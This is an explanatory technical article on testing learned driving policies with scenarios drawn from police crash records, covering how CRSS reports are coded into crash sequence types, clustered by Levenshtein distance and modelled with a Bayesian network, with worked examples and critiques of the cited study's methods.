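# Testing learned driving policies on scenarios drawn from a Bayesian network of crash records

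## What does it mean to draw driving tests from crash records?

Scenario-based testing puts an automated vehicle, or its software in a simulator, through traffic situations that a tester has chosen beforehand. Engineers can invent these situations, extract them from recordings of ordinary traffic, or take them from police crash reports. Crash reports are attractive because every situation in them led to a crash. A statistical model called a Bayesian network can condense many thousands of these reports into probabilities, such as how often crashes at traffic lights involve a left turn, or how often they happen in rain. A tester can then draw test situations according to those probabilities.

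The vehicles run an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task without human supervision within stated limits, called its operational design domain (ODD). *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) uses the definition from the engineering society SAE, in which an ODD is the set of operating conditions, such as place, time of day, weather and type of road, under which a system "is specifically designed to function". The paper's example is a particular highway in Stockholm in sunny weather.

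### The trouble with counting miles

The obvious way to find out whether an automated vehicle is safe is to drive it and count the crashes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, worked out how long this takes. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death, and write R for the probability of getting through any one mile without one. A fleet that is only as good as human drivers has R = 0.9999999891, and it completes n clean miles with probability Rⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the fleet is at least as safe as people, n must be large enough to push that probability down to 5%:

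n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years, and a single death along the way would raise the number of miles required. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20%, rather than only bound it. The same hundred cars would need about 400 years to drive that far. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so by the formula used to bound the death rate, about 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to bound the injury rate.

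Fleets have since grown. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It counted 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than it would expect of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Road miles can now show how a fleet compares with human drivers on injuries, but only after its cars have carried passengers for years. Waymo describes the figures as retrospective and uses other methods to decide whether a system is ready. The figures also cover only the conditions the fleet met, and its cities have no appreciable snowfall. A developer who has changed the software, or wants to move to a snowy city, needs evidence sooner than road driving can supply it.

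### One left turn at three levels of detail

In scenario-based testing, testers choose which situations to test instead of waiting for them to occur in traffic. A scenario here means a sequence of actions by road users and the surroundings in which it happens. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) gives the standard definition of a test case as a scenario plus criteria for passing or failing it.

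Experts listing hazards need scenarios described in plain language, while a simulator needs a numerical value for every detail. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) therefore proposed three levels of detail, called functional, logical and concrete, and most later work has kept these names. The left turn described below shows how the levels fit together. Its details come from *An Approach for the Selection and Description of Elements* (Rao, Deosthale and colleagues, 2021), a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency.

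The functional scenario is a one-sentence description in which the vehicle under test goes straight on at a junction while an oncoming car turns left across its path. It does not specify speeds, weather or the shape of the junction.

The logical scenario turns the sentence into variables with ranges. In the NHTSA report, the oncoming car travels at 5 to 55 mph. The road has one to three lanes, each 8 to 14 feet wide, and its friction is between 0.1 and 1. Another variable sets where the two cars would meet if neither reacted, as a percentage of the tested vehicle's width. It ranges from −25 to 125 to include near misses. The logical scenario also covers other traffic, since a car waiting in the opposite turning lane can hide the one about to turn.

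The concrete scenario has one value for each variable. In a draft NHTSA test procedure, the tested vehicle approaches at 25 mph while the other car slows from 25 to 15 mph and turns. In a variant, the other car pulls away from rest. The scenario also needs values for the remaining variables, such as a single 12-foot lane, dry asphalt and a predicted impact at the middle of the bumper. With the added criterion that the cars must not touch, it becomes a test case that two laboratories can run in the same way.

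A logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones, so a tester must choose which to run and how often. Menzel and colleagues allow for this choice by letting a logical scenario include probability distributions for its ranges and correlations between variables, such as curve radius and lane width. The probabilities with which a tester draws scenarios are called the test distribution, and crash records are one source for them.

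### What a crash report contains

NHTSA maintains a national sample of police crash reports called the Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS). The files for 2016 to 2018 hold about 150,000 crashes, weighted to represent about 20 million. *Intersection Two-Vehicle Crash Scenario Specification for Automated Vehicle Safety Evaluation* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2022) describes how the database divides each crash into linked records for the crash, the vehicles, the people and the events. Codes for each vehicle record what it was doing just before the crash, what made its situation critical, and what the driver did, if anything, to avoid the collision. The database also lists the harmful and harmless events in order. Other entries cover the weather, light, speed limit, type of junction, traffic signs or signals, whether a driver was speeding, and how badly anyone was hurt.

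The database thus records a left-turn crash as a short ordered list of codes with a description of its setting. This record is more detailed than a functional scenario because it includes the order of events and the conditions, but it isn't a concrete scenario because it lacks the cars' second-by-second positions and speeds. Many crashes are also missing from the database. According to an NHTSA estimate cited by Waymo, 32% of crashes with injuries are never reported to the police.

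Researchers sorted crashes into types long before anyone needed tests for driverless cars. From the 1990s on, they did this to decide which warning and braking systems were worth building. General Motors listed 44 typical crashes, including one in which a driver sees an oncoming car but misjudges whether there is time to turn left. Another entry, labelled "New", covers crashes that might not have happened without some new safety technology.

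NHTSA's landmark *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007) combined the General Motors list with an older government one and applied the result to the national crash data for 2004. It identified 37 pre-crash scenarios, each defined by the vehicles' movements and the critical event just before the crash. These scenarios account for about 5,942,000 police-reported crashes involving cars and other light vehicles. Even without the last category, "other", they cover about 99.4% of such crashes. The left turn across the path of an oncoming car appears twice, once for junctions with signals and once for junctions without.

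Najm and colleagues ranked the scenarios by more than one measure, and the order depends on the measure. Running into a stopped vehicle was the most frequent scenario, with 975,000 crashes, compared with 529,000 in which a driver lost control without having started a manoeuvre. But loss of control accounted for 478,000 lost years of healthy life, compared with 240,000 for the stopped vehicle. Two testers could therefore both follow the national crash data, yet one who draws from these two scenarios by frequency will run nearly twice as many stopped-vehicle tests, while one who draws by harm will run twice as many loss-of-control tests.

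However, a list of crash types with totals doesn't show how often conditions occur together. A test needs a value for both rain and darkness, for example, but separate percentages for each among left-turn crashes don't show how often the two coincide. Song and colleagues also argued that earlier crash typologies took too little account of how a crash unfolds. They group crashes by the order of events, into what they call sequence types, and then use a Bayesian network to model how those types are associated with conditions and injuries.

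### A Bayesian network with three variables

A Bayesian network consists of a graph and a set of tables. The graph has one node for each variable and arrows between some of the nodes, and no path of arrows leads back to its start. If an arrow runs from one variable to another, the first is a parent of the second. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

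Take a toy world of crashes at junctions with three variables. *Control* is either a traffic light or none. *Crash type* is either a left-turn crash or a rear-end crash. *Injury* is yes or no. One arrow runs from control to crash type and another from crash type to injury. Five invented numbers complete the network:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Traffic light | 0.5 |
| Left-turn crash, given a traffic light | 0.3 |
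| Left-turn crash, given no traffic light | 0.5 |
| Injury, given a left-turn crash | 0.6 |
| Injury, given a rear-end crash | 0.2 |

The remaining probabilities follow by subtraction. A rear-end crash given a traffic light, for instance, has probability 0.7.

The joint probability of a full combination of values is the product of one entry from each variable's table:

P(control, crash type, injury) = P(control) × P(crash type | control) × P(injury | crash type)

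The upright bar means "given". A left-turn crash at a traffic light with an injury has probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.09. Larger networks work the same way, with one factor for each variable given its parents.

Now suppose a tester cares only about crashes that hurt people and wants to know how many of them are left-turn crashes. This is a conditional probability: keep the crashes with injuries, discard the rest, and take the share of left turns in what remains. Four combinations include an injury:

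- light, left turn: 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.09
- no light, left turn: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15
- light, rear-end: 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.07
- no light, rear-end: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05

The four products add up to 0.36, of which the left turns make up 0.24. So P(left turn | injury) = 0.24 / 0.36, or two thirds, compared with 0.4 among all crashes in the toy world. We can also use the same products to infer the setting from the outcome. Given an injury, the probability that there was a traffic light is 0.16 / 0.36, or about 0.44, down from 0.5 among all crashes.

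The 0.3 in the table is the share of crashes at traffic lights that involved a left turn. We can't calculate the chance that a left turn at a traffic light ends in a crash from this table, because the data don't include turns completed without a crash.

With three variables, one could count every combination directly instead of using a network, but with real records there are soon too many combinations for the data. Song and colleagues worked with 39,850 crashes and 55 sequence types. Crossing those types with their seven classes of weather, seven of lighting and six of injury gives 16,170 combinations, or about two and a half crashes for each, before adding speed limits or traffic signals. A network needs smaller tables because it leaves out some arrows, and each missing arrow is an assumption. In the toy example, the assumption is that once the crash type is known, the traffic light has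 no further bearing on injury. If cars drive faster at junctions with lights, that is false, and the graph needs a third arrow. An algorithm can choose the arrows from the data, but that does not settle what they mean.

### Programmed and learned drivers

The driver in such a test is software. Rao and colleagues divide a generic ADS into sensing, perception, planning and control. Choosing what to do next is part of planning, and the driving policy is whatever makes that choice.

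Engineers write the rules of a programmed policy by hand. One rule might require the car to brake if an oncoming car has begun to turn and would reach its lane within three seconds. A tester can read the rule and place tests on either side of that threshold. In a learned driving policy, the choice of action comes wholly or largely from a model trained on data, which may be recordings of human driving or practice in a simulator. The code contains no three-second threshold for a tester to find. The policy may handle the turning car in daylight and in rain but misjudge it against a low sun, and nobody could discover this by reading the software. Zhang and colleagues count the inductive nature of learning-based methods among the causes of performance limits that remain even when no part has broken. Many systems combine learned models and rules, either by applying rules to the output of learned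 perception or by using rules to check what a learned planner proposes.

A tester can find some of the hard cases for a programmed driving policy from its rules, but testing a learned policy depends much more on an outside source of situations and on how fully that source describes them. Rao and colleagues deliberately left out sensing and perception, so their scenario descriptions include whether it is raining but not how hard. For a policy that works from camera images, how hard it is raining may determine whether it passes the test.

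Using a network of crash records as that outside source raises two questions. The first is technical, namely how a query, which fixes some variables and returns the distribution of others, becomes a test distribution. The main worked case is the study by Song and colleagues of two-vehicle crashes at intersections, which make up more than a quarter of all crashes on American roads. The second and harder question is whether a distribution built from human crashes suits a driver that does not fail as people do. Song and colleagues argue that automated vehicles can reasonably be expected to handle the situations that people find difficult, since they are meant to replace human drivers. That is hard to dispute as a minimum requirement, but it leaves open whether those situations are also the difficult ones for a learned policy. Song and colleagues are careful on this point, calling crash data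 a good source of scenarios that "may also be challenging for AVs".

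## How does a police report become a crash sequence type?

A police report consists of a form, a diagram and a short narrative. A sequence type is a label, such as k3, for a group of crashes that unfolded in much the same way. NHTSA does the first part of the conversion. According to its *Crash Report Sampling System Analytical User's Manual, 2016-2024* (2026), the agency samples reports from police forces at 60 sites, and trained staff turn each report into about 120 coded entries, using only what the report contains. The agency samples some kinds of crash more heavily, including those with deaths or serious injuries, so each sampled crash carries a weight, the number of crashes nationwide that it represents.

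Song and colleagues then filtered the crashes, renumbered the vehicles, wrote each crash as a string of codes and grouped similar strings.

### Which crashes remain

From about 150,000 crashes, the filters leave 39,850, which stand for about 5.9 million. Each of them happened at an intersection or in connection with one and involved exactly two vehicles, both in traffic. Both had to be cars, utility vehicles or light trucks of no more than 10,000 pounds. Song and colleagues excluded:

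- crashes related to alcohol
- crashes in work zones
- crashes involving parked or working vehicles
- crashes involving buses, emergency vehicles or other special-use vehicles
- crashes in which a vehicle was towing a trailer

They expected such crashes to unfold so differently from ordinary ones that each kind would need its own analysis. Excluding them is a sensible way to get clean groups, but it removes situations that an automated vehicle will meet. Crashes in which a turning car hits a pedestrian are missing because they involve only one vehicle. Motorcycle crashes are missing because of the limit on vehicle types, and they matter a good deal for left turns. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors*, examined fatal crashes from 2016 to 2020 in the kind of urban setting where ride-hailing cars work. In 42% of the crashes between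 a passenger vehicle and a motorcycle, the passenger vehicle had turned left across the path of an oncoming rider.

### Which car is Vehicle 1?

CRSS numbers the vehicles in a crash "sequentially" without giving a basis for the order. A car turning left may therefore be Vehicle 1 in one record and Vehicle 2 in another, which would make two identical crashes look different. Song and colleagues renumbered the vehicles by starting position and path, using a diagram of crash types that comes with the database.

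The diagram sorts two-vehicle crashes into ten configurations, lettered D to M, and gives each vehicle's role a number. In configuration J, for example, role 68 is a car turning left and role 69 is an oncoming car going straight. The new rule always labels the car in role 68 as Vehicle 1 and the car in role 69 as Vehicle 2. In some other roles, vehicles keep their original numbers. Fixed vehicle numbers let a tester replace either car with the system under test and know which role it has.

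### Seven codes for a left-turn crash

Each vehicle has three pre-crash entries: its movement, the critical event, and the attempt to avoid the collision. NHTSA's coders use the officer's narrative and diagram to list the events of the whole crash in chronological order.

Song and colleagues joined these entries into one string. The string begins with the three entries for the vehicle that the first event on the list belongs to, followed by the other vehicle's three entries and then the event list.

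The most common string in type k3 is 2ST-2OEO-2N-1L-1L-1N-2XV. The digit at the start of each code is the vehicle's number.

| Code | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2ST | Movement | Vehicle 2 is going straight |
| 2OEO | Critical event | The other vehicle enters Vehicle 2's lane, from the opposite direction or by turning into it |
| 2N | Avoidance | What Vehicle 2's driver did is unknown, unreported or in the category "other" |
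| 1L | Movement | Vehicle 1 is turning left |
| 1L | Critical event | Vehicle 1's own left turn makes the crash imminent |
| 1N | Avoidance | What Vehicle 1's driver did is unknown, unreported or in the category "other" |
| 2XV | Event list | Vehicle 2 collides with the other vehicle |

Nearly 93% of the strings (36,924 of 39,850) have exactly seven codes, like this one. The longest have sixteen. In one of those, both cars leave the road after the collision and each hits three fixed objects.

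The first six codes are grouped by vehicle, not listed in chronological order. Vehicle 2's block comes first in the example because the collision is listed under Vehicle 2. Each block always gives movement, danger and response in that order, so in a string of seven codes, only the order of the two vehicles' blocks can vary.

Song and colleagues treat the leading vehicle as the one that hit the other. This fits most types, including k3, where the car going straight hits the car turning left. It does not fit type d6, a group of rear-end crashes that represents about 39,000 cases, because the most common string in d6 would then describe a stationary car driving into a moving one. The order of the blocks therefore does not reliably show which vehicle hit the other.

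### From 160 categories to 71

The original database has 20 categories for movement, 57 for critical event, 14 for avoidance and 69 for the event list, 160 in all. Each category can apply to either vehicle, so there are 320 possible codes and 320¹⁶ possible strings of length sixteen. With so many categories, nearly identical crashes would rarely match. Song and colleagues therefore merged similar categories, leaving 14 for movement, 29 for critical event, 11 for avoidance and 17 for the event list, 71 in all.

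Some mergers lose little information. Accelerating and starting from rest now share a code, and trees, walls and kerbs all count as fixed objects. The merger behind OEO, the second code in the example, loses more. OEO covers both a vehicle that crosses over from the oncoming lane and one that comes out of a side street and turns, which the original categories distinguish.

As a result, the string decoded above is also the most common one in type j3. In j3, the two cars approach each other on the same road and one turns left across the other's path. In k3, the turning car pulls out of a side street onto the other car's road. A simulator would therefore have to start the turning car on a different road in each case. Types j2 and k4 also share their most common string. Only the configuration letter, which comes from the crash diagram rather than the string, distinguishes the crashes in each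 pair.

### How far apart are two crashes?

Grouping requires a measure of how different two strings are. Song and colleagues used the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-code insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one string into the other. They based this choice on Song's (2021) doctoral dissertation, *Traffic Crash Patterns and Causations based on Sequence of Events*, which developed a method for choosing event codes and distance measures and tried it on single-vehicle crashes on interstate highways.

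Trying every possible set of edits would take too long, so an algorithm builds the answer up from shorter pieces. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i codes of one string and the first j codes of the other. Turning i codes into nothing takes i deletions, and building j codes from nothing takes j insertions:

D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j

Every other value follows from three neighbours:

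D(i, j) = min{ D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + c }

The three terms stand for a deletion, an insertion and a replacement. The value c is 0 if the codes at positions i and j are the same and 1 if they differ.

Song and colleagues illustrate the distance with the strings ABCD and ACB. Filling in the values row by row gives this table:

| | start | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
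| **start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **B** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **D** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The distance is 2, the value in the bottom right corner. Deleting the B from ABCD leaves ACD, and replacing the D with a B then gives ACB. Inserting a C after the A and deleting the last two letters also gives ACB, but that takes three edits, and the distance is the smallest number of edits that works.

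The preprint's pseudocode takes the maximum where it should take the minimum, and it counts a replacement even when the codes match. If every edit counts as 1, that version always returns the sum of the two lengths, so two identical strings of seven codes would be 14 apart. The mistake is probably only in the printed pseudocode, since the formula in the same paper uses the minimum and the calculations ran in TraMineR, an established software library for comparing sequences.

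The most common strings of j2 and j3 both describe a left turn across the path of an oncoming car. They share six of their seven codes, but the two blocks are in opposite order and the collision is listed under a different vehicle. The Levenshtein distance between them is 7, as large as for two strings of that length with no code in common. Changing a driver's response from "unknown" to "braked" adds only 1. The distance therefore depends heavily on which block comes first, although the meaning of that order can be uncertain, as type d6 shows.

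### Grouping the strings

Song and colleagues grouped the strings within each configuration. Rear-end crashes make up well over a third of the data, and if they had grouped all the strings together, the large groups would have absorbed rare crashes that may make hard tests.

The grouping method is k-medoid clustering. A medoid is the member of a group with the smallest total distance to the others, so every group has a real crash at its centre. An average would make no sense here, because there is nothing halfway between turning left and going straight. The algorithm starts with k crashes as medoids and assigns every other crash to the nearest one. It then tests whether a different member would make a better centre, and it repeats these steps until no exchange helps. In the weighted version, the quantity to be made small is

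Σ wᵢ · d(xᵢ, mᵢ),

where d is the Levenshtein distance between crash xᵢ and its medoid mᵢ, and wᵢ is the crash's sampling weight. A crash that stands for 300 others pulls on the centre 300 times as hard as one that stands only for itself, and any later step that leaves the weights out will describe a different population.

The algorithm takes the number of groups, k, as an input. Song and colleagues tried every k from 2 to 25 and compared four measures of quality. One is the average silhouette width. For each crash, let a be its average distance to the other crashes in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), which is close to 1 when the crash fits its group well and negative when it would fit better in another. Hubert's gamma and the point biserial correlation measure how well large distances between crashes coincide with membership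 of different groups. Higher values are better for all three. Hubert's C compares the distances within groups with the smallest distances the data allow, and lower values are better.

For rear-end crashes they chose k = 12, where the first three measures were satisfactorily high and the last satisfactorily low. That choice involves judgement, since the four measures need not agree on a single best number. The same procedure in the other configurations brought the total to 55 types:

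| Configuration | Weighted share of crashes | Sequence types |
|---|---|---|
| Rear end (D) | 39.1% | 12 |
| Turn across path (J) | 18.6% | 3 |
| Turn into path (K) | 17.2% | 9 |
| Straight crossing paths (L) | 15.9% | 14 |
| Sideswipe or angle, same direction (F) | 5.1% | 9 |
| Backing and other (M) | 3.5% | 2 |
| Four rare configurations (E, G, H, I) | 0.6% | 6 |

The number of types in a configuration has little to do with how common that configuration is. Running one test per type would mean fourteen tests with cars on straight crossing paths and only three with a turn across another car's path, although the turns cause more crashes. Some types are rare, with only eight sampled crashes for e3 and nine for h1. Grouping by configuration kept these types from being lost, but eight crashes are too few to show much about the weather or light in which such a crash tends to happen.

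Some labels also fit their groups much better than others. The most common string accounts for 89% of type d12, in which a car going straight runs into a stopped one, but 43% of k3 and 6% of type u. Type u is labeled as a U-turn, but one of its next most common strings doesn't include one.

Type d12, the largest, makes up 17.1% of all the crashes. Its most common string differs from those of d11 and d7 only in the code for how the driver behind responded. In d11 that driver did nothing, in d7 the driver braked, and in d12 the response is coded as unknown, unreported or other. The three types therefore differ partly in how the cars moved and partly in how much the officer wrote down. With fuller reports, some d12 crashes would have been classified as d7 or d11. A tester who draws d12 still has to decide whether the simulated driver behind brakes.

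### Grouping without the order of events

Nitsche, Thomas and colleagues grouped junction crashes by their attributes alone in *Pre-crash scenarios at road junctions* (2017). They used 1,056 British crashes from a project that sent investigators to the scene. They described each crash from the point of view of one car with five variables: the worst injury, the shape of the junction, the kind of road user the car collided with, its manoeuvre and the point of first impact. They also used k-medoid clustering, but measured the distance between two crashes by counting the variables on which they differed. This gave thirteen groups for T-junctions and six for crossroads.

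Within each group they then searched for conditions that often occurred together. In one group of 46 cases, all involved someone being killed or seriously hurt. In most of them the car was going straight on, a side road joined from the left, and the first impact was at the car's front. The search split this group into two scenarios. In one, the road is dry and an oncoming car turns right across the first car's path, the British equivalent of an American left turn. In the other, the road is wet and a car pulls out of the side road.

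Injury is one of the five variables that determine which scenario a crash belongs to, so two crashes that began the same way can end up in different groups because one was faster or a passenger was frailer. Song and colleagues left injury out of the strings and used the Bayesian network to relate it to the types afterwards. That suits testing better because a tester has to set up the situation before knowing how it will end.

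In *Determination of functional scenarios for intersection collisions*, Bangert, Lubash and colleagues, including co-authors from Waymo, instead generated artificial crashes with evenly spread features and trained a decision tree to tell them from real ones. The tree's branches separate out the combinations of features in which real crashes are concentrated. Pruning the tree left 44 configurations. The data came from a smaller federal sample with scene diagrams, from which the researchers read details such as the angle between the roads, parked cars and obstructed views. Their groups therefore capture more about the junction itself than the 55 types do.

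The order of events is most informative when something happens after the first collision. In type l7, two cars collide on crossing paths, and the struck car runs off the road to the right and hits a fixed object. A list of attributes could record that a car hit both another car and a fixed object without showing which it hit first. But strings with more than seven codes make up only 7% of the data. For the rest, the advantage over the British groups comes mainly from recording movement, danger and response for both vehicles, and a table with six columns could hold the same information.

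### What the codes leave out

None of the codes gives a speed, distance or time. Kusano and colleagues point out that crashes in the same coded category can vary widely. Two cars on straight crossing paths may have pulled away slowly from a four-way stop, or one may have run a red light at full speed. These crashes differ in how easily a driver could have avoided them and how badly they could hurt people. Inattention is probably underreported, and without video it is hard to establish what blocked a driver's view.

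Kusano and colleagues also distinguish two roles that the strings do not record. The initiator does something surprising, and the responder has to act to avoid a conflict. The initiator is not always legally at fault. For example, a driver who brakes suddenly for a child is the initiator, even if the tailgater behind is to blame for the collision. In k3 the turning car looks like the initiator, but if the other car had been going far too fast, its speed might have been the surprise, and the string would be the same.

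Some of these gaps come from how the strings were built, not from the police reports. NHTSA codes whether a vehicle was skidding before the impact and whether it had left its lane, but the strings include neither. The database also has codes for a driver cited for running a red light and for a view obscured by glare or a parked vehicle. Song and colleagues used none of these in the strings or as conditions in their network. If an officer noted low sun, which can mislead a learned policy, a tester could recover that detail from the original records but not from the label k3.

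## How is the network learned, and what do its arrows mean?

Once each crash has a label such as k3, that label becomes one of sixteen variables in the network. The other fifteen come from the same crash records:

| Group | Variables |
|---|---|
| Crash | sequence type |
| Outcomes | worst injury, manner of collision (such as angle or front to rear) |
| Driver factors | speeding, careless driving, reckless driving, did not see, improper control |
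| Surroundings | urban or rural, day or night, lighting, weather, type of intersection, speed limit, road surface, traffic control |

Speed limit, traffic control and the driver factors have a value for each vehicle, so "Sign + none" means that Vehicle 1 faced a sign and Vehicle 2 faced neither a sign nor a signal. Some driver factors hardly vary. Improper control, for example, appears in only 0.5% of the crashes, about 200 cases spread over 55 sequence types.

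Building the network takes two steps. Structure learning determines the arrows, and parameter learning fills in the tables. Song and colleagues did both with bnlearn, a library for the statistical language R.

### Choosing the arrows

Sixteen variables form 120 pairs. Even if the variables had a fixed order and arrows could only run forwards, each pair could have an arrow or not, which gives 2¹²⁰ possible graphs, more than 10³⁶. No program can try them all, so Song and colleagues used hill climbing, which improves one graph step by step:

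1. Start with a graph, by default one without arrows.
2. Try every change to a single arrow (adding, removing or reversing one) that does not create a loop.
3. Make the change that raises the graph's score the most.
4. Repeat until no single change raises the score.

The final graph is better than all its neighbours, but a quite different graph might be better still. The usual remedy, according to bnlearn's *structure-learning* page, is to restart the search from random graphs. The software doesn't do this unless the user asks it to, and Song and colleagues report no restarts.

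The score is the Akaike information criterion (AIC). It rewards a graph for fitting the data and penalises it for the number of probabilities it needs. The manual page bnlearn's *Score of the Bayesian network* gives it as

score = ln L − k,

where L is the probability that the fitted network assigns to the whole data set, and k is the number of probabilities that have to be estimated. The textbook version is 2k − 2 ln L, for which lower is better. Dividing it by −2 gives the software's version, for which higher is better. The preprint prints ln L − 2k, which matches neither, and Song's dissertation has the same formula. Since bnlearn did the calculations, the penalty was presumably k.

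The toy world of traffic lights and left turns shows what the penalty does. Take 1,000 crashes, half of them at lights. Left turns account for 150 of the 500 crashes at lights and 250 of the 500 elsewhere. Without an arrow from control to crash type, the network has to use the overall left-turn share of 0.4 everywhere, and the log-likelihood of the crash types is

400 ln 0.4 + 600 ln 0.6 ≈ −673.0.

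With the arrow, each kind of junction gets its own share:

150 ln 0.3 + 350 ln 0.7 + 500 ln 0.5 ≈ −652.0.

The arrow improves the fit by 21.0 but adds one probability, which carries a penalty of 1, so the score rises by 20.0 and hill climbing keeps the arrow. With only 20 crashes in the same proportions, the fit would improve by 0.42, less than the penalty, and hill climbing would leave the arrow out. The penalty limits the number of arrows that reflect chance patterns in a few crashes.

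### The learned graph

Sequence type is at the centre of the learned graph. Song's dissertation, which contains an earlier version of the study, lists twenty arrows with their strengths. Eight of them start at sequence type, and none points to it.

| Arrow from sequence type to | Strength |
|---|---|
| Manner of collision | −31,693.6 |
| Traffic control | −12,347.0 |
| Worst injury | −2,065.7 |
| Speeding | −1,536.6 |
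| Careless driving | −1,106.3 |
| Did not see | −198.1 |
| Improper control | −139.8 |
| Day or night | −131.9 |

bnlearn's *Measure arc strength* defines an arrow's strength as the change in the graph's score from removing that arrow and keeping the rest of the graph the same. A large negative number means the network would fit much worse without the arrow, and a positive number means it would score better. In the toy example with 1,000 crashes, the strength is −20.0.

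These numbers measure evidence, not the size of an effect, because they are summed over all crashes and so grow with the data. The strongest link is partly a matter of definition. Type d12, for example, contains only rear-end crashes, so the type already suggests a front-to-rear collision. A tester learns more from the link with traffic control, since the strings contain no code for signs or signals.

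Some of the other twelve arrows are unsurprising, such as those from weather to road surface and from day or night to lighting. Weather connects to sequence type only through the day-or-night variable, so among daytime crashes the network assigns rain the same probability for every sequence type.

Even that connection depends on the choice of score. The table for day or night has one row for each combination of sequence type and urban or rural setting, which makes 110 rows with one free probability each. Removing the arrow from sequence type would leave 2 rows and remove 108 probabilities. AIC subtracts one point per probability, so the arrow's strength of −131.9 means that it improves the log-likelihood by about 240, more than the 108 points subtracted. The Bayesian information criterion, bnlearn's default score, subtracts half the logarithm of the number of records per probability, here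 5.3 points. That would total 572 points for the arrow, and the graph would score better without it. Weather would then be linked to sequence type only by a chain of five arrows through manner of collision, speed limit, urban or rural setting, and day or night.

Song and colleagues made one manual change to the learned graph, removing an arrow from lighting to weather to simplify it. They also tested the graph's stability by learning two networks from subsets of the variables. The links among sequence type and the two outcomes stayed the same when the network included only those three variables. Leaving out the outcomes slightly changed the graph around type of intersection and speed limit, as one would expect, because manner of collision, one of the outcomes, is a parent of both in the full graph.

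These checks show that the central links do not depend on which other variables are present, but not whether the same arrows would appear in another sample of crashes. To test that, bnlearn can relearn the network from many resampled data sets, 200 by default, and count how often each arrow appears and in which direction. Song and colleagues do not report such a test, which would be most useful for the weakest arrows, such as the one from urban or rural setting to day or night, with a strength of only −3.8.

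### Filling the tables

Once the arrows are set, learning the parameters is mostly counting. The simplest method, maximum likelihood, estimates the probability that both cars faced a signal in a k3 crash as the share of k3 crashes in which both did. According to bnlearn's manual, neither the scoring function nor the fitting function has a setting for sampling weights, and Song and colleagues mention weights only for the clustering. The tables therefore probably describe the sample, which overrepresents deaths and serious injuries, rather than American crashes as a whole.

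Counting alone would need a large table to show which traffic control and which type of intersection go with each sequence type. There are 55 sequence types, 17 pairs of traffic controls and 4 types of intersection:

55 × 17 × 4 = 3,740 cells.

The 39,850 records would give each cell fewer than eleven crashes on average, and they are spread very unevenly. Type e3 has eight crashes for its 68 cells, so at least 60 are empty. Even for k3, a much more common type, half of the 68 cells have an average count below one according to the published query.

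The network does not need this large table because it assumes that sequence type gives no further information about intersection type once traffic control and manner of collision are known. In the learned graph, only those two variables are parents of intersection type. With the six manners of collision that Song and colleagues list, the table for intersection type has 17 × 6 × 4 = 408 entries, and the table for traffic control has 55 × 17 = 935.

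The smaller tables still have gaps. The eight crashes of type e3 can fill at most eight of the 17 traffic-control entries, and maximum likelihood gives the others a probability of zero. A tester who draws from the network would never see those combinations with e3, although they may be missing only because the sample was too small.

Smoothing avoids the zeros by adding imaginary crashes, spread evenly over the cells. It is the Bayesian option described in bnlearn's *Fit the parameters of a Bayesian network*. If N crashes belong to a sequence type, n of them have a particular traffic control, and the user chooses a total of s imaginary crashes for the table, the estimate is

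P(traffic control | sequence type) = (n + s/935) / (N + s/55).

With s = 1, an empty cell of type e3 gets a probability of about 1 in 7,500, which is practically zero for a tester who runs a few thousand simulations. With s = 935, or one imaginary crash per cell, it gets 4%. At least nine cells are empty, so at least 36% of e3 tests would then use a traffic control that no recorded e3 crash had. Smoothing also treats impossible combinations the same as rare ones.

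If no crash has a certain combination of parent values, such as a particular manner of collision with a particular pair of controls, maximum likelihood gives no estimate because it would have to divide by zero. The software can instead fill that row of the table with equal probabilities, which would make a roundabout as likely as a four-way junction. Song and colleagues name the software but don't say which method they used for the tables, so a small probability in their results could come from a few real crashes or from smoothing.

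### The expert's graph

Most people would draw some of the arrows the other way because, for example, a traffic light affects which crashes happen at a junction. Song and colleagues therefore built an alternative graph from their own knowledge of traffic, adding arrows from driver factors and surroundings to sequence type. These arrows were very weak, some with strengths above zero, so they kept the learned graph. In his dissertation, Song goes further and concludes that the idea that sequence type depends on these factors was "not supported by the data".

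The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because the score penalises such a graph for its size. Every new parent multiplies the number of rows in the table for sequence type, and each row contains 54 free probabilities. With traffic control as the only parent, the table has 17 × 54 = 918 free probabilities. Adding speeding and weather, with seven values each, raises that to 44,982, which is more than the number of crashes in the data. An arrow can represent a real influence and still not improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for that many probabilities.

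A fairer test reverses a single arrow, so that in the toy world it runs from the crash type to the traffic light. Left-turn crashes make up 0.4 of all crashes, and 0.375 of those happen at a light, so the probability of a left-turn crash at a light is 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.15. The original tables give the same result, 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Both graphs need three probabilities and fit every possible data set equally well, so they always have the same score.

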